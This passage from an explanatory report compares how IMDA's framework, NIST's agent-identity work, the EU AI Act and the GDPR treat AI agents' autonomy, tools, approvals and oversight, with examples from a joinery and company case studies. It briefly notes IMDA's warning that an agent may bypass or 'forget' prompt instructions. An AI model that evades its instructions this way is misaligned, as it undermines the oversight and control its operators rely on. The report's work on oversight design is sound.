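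IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides its own steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* draws a similar distinction between agency and autonomy. In IMDA's risk assessment, an agent's autonomy affects how likely a mistake is, while the reach of its actions and the difficulty of undoing them affect how bad the mistake would be.

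A firm should then limit the agent by giving it only the tools and data the task needs, making it follow a written procedure where one exists, and having a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers controls in the software to instructions in the prompt. It warns users of OpenClaw that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions.

Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Its permissions should normally expire. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A central register should list every agent so that the firm can remove the ones it no longer needs. At the joinery, such a register would have shown the rule that was still running after the bookkeeper left.

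IMDA suggests asking for human approval in four kinds of situation:

| When a person should approve | Example at the joinery |
|---|---|
| The stakes are high, for instance because the action may create liability | Agreeing instalments |
| Nobody can reverse the action | Sending a letter or paying a supplier |
| The agent behaves unusually | Opening payroll files while looking into an invoice |
| The user has asked to approve it | Refunding more than £50 |

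Version C meets these recommendations because it sends nothing without approval, while version E would need substantial changes. Version A also sends letters that nobody can take back, but the framework mainly covers agents built on generative models and acknowledges that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better.

In the framework, IMDA also asks firms to check on the people who approve an agent's actions. A reviewer who almost never rejects anything, or who answers within seconds, may have stopped reading, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove this, just as the rate alone was ambiguous for clinicians responding to drug warnings. If the reviewer can't be reached, IMDA suggests blocking the action by default, as the joinery's policy did when the owner was on holiday.

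In one of IMDA's case studies, a bank uses rule-triggering as a safety limit. Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. One of its limits is "No self-initiation of actions", which means that the agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them. The bank also gives each agent a narrow task, and people review the results at critical points and make the final decision.

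Another company, Dayos, decides how much to automate by the type of request. It scored its internal IT tickets on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For about another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what firms consider sensible than of how well the limits work.

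### NIST and the identity of agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet produced a comparable set of limits. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agents in February 2026 (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three aims as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

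The work on identity bears most directly on what an agent may do. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper consisting mostly of questions for companies, such as how to identify an agent within a firm and how AI agents differ from other software agents. Elsewhere, NIST argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. Event-triggered agents in Copilot Studio fall short of this because they run on their builder's credentials. If the joinery's bookkeeper built one, the bank's records might not show whether she or the agent had opened an account.

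NIST continued this work in the autumn with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in a series on agents' identity and permissions. In November, it released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

In the November draft, "Agentic SI Systems" means agentic AI systems, not a new and more powerful class of agent. In an order of 29 September, the White House told federal agencies to use "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that legal definitions stay the same for now.

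### What each test depends on

| Source | What it depends on | Is it binding? | Does it use numbered levels of autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3 | How the system produces its output | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | What the system is for | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The effect on a person, and whether a human really decided | Yes | No |
| IMDA's framework | What the agent can do, and how freely | No | No |
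| NIST's work on identity | Whose authority the agent acts under | No | No |

IMDA comes closest to a numbered scale. It describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from the five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but it doesn't number them and it changes what they mean. At IMDA's lowest degree of autonomy, a person approves every action the agent takes, whereas a user who only approves is at level 4 of 5 on the original scale. Version B, whose only output is a letter that the owner approves, could therefore be near the top of the original scale and at the bottom of IMDA's. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, but these are internal categories.

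A developer who relies on an autonomy level to judge their legal obligations can therefore overestimate or underestimate them. Version A is at level 5 on the scale of user roles, yet the AI Act almost certainly doesn't cover it. A tool that rates customers' credit and leaves the decision to the lender could be at level 1, since it only makes suggestions. It may still be a high-risk system under the AI Act, and after the SCHUFA ruling its rating may count as an automated decision. An autonomy certificate would not change either result.

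Writing levels into the law might not help. Osmond and Jego object that levels hide the change of architecture from chatbot to agent. They warn that defining agentic AI as level 4 or 5 would create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which can already plan and use tools. A developer could also move an agent down to level 3 by letting it ask the user questions, without reducing its access.

An autonomy level is still useful as part of the evidence. Article 14 requires oversight to suit a system's autonomy, and IMDA treats autonomy as one of several signs of how likely mistakes are. But a developer should also record how the system produces its outputs, whom they affect, what its tools can change and what the approver actually reviews. If the owner starts using version C to decide who may pay by instalments, the legal duties that apply may change substantially even if the system's level stays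 the same.
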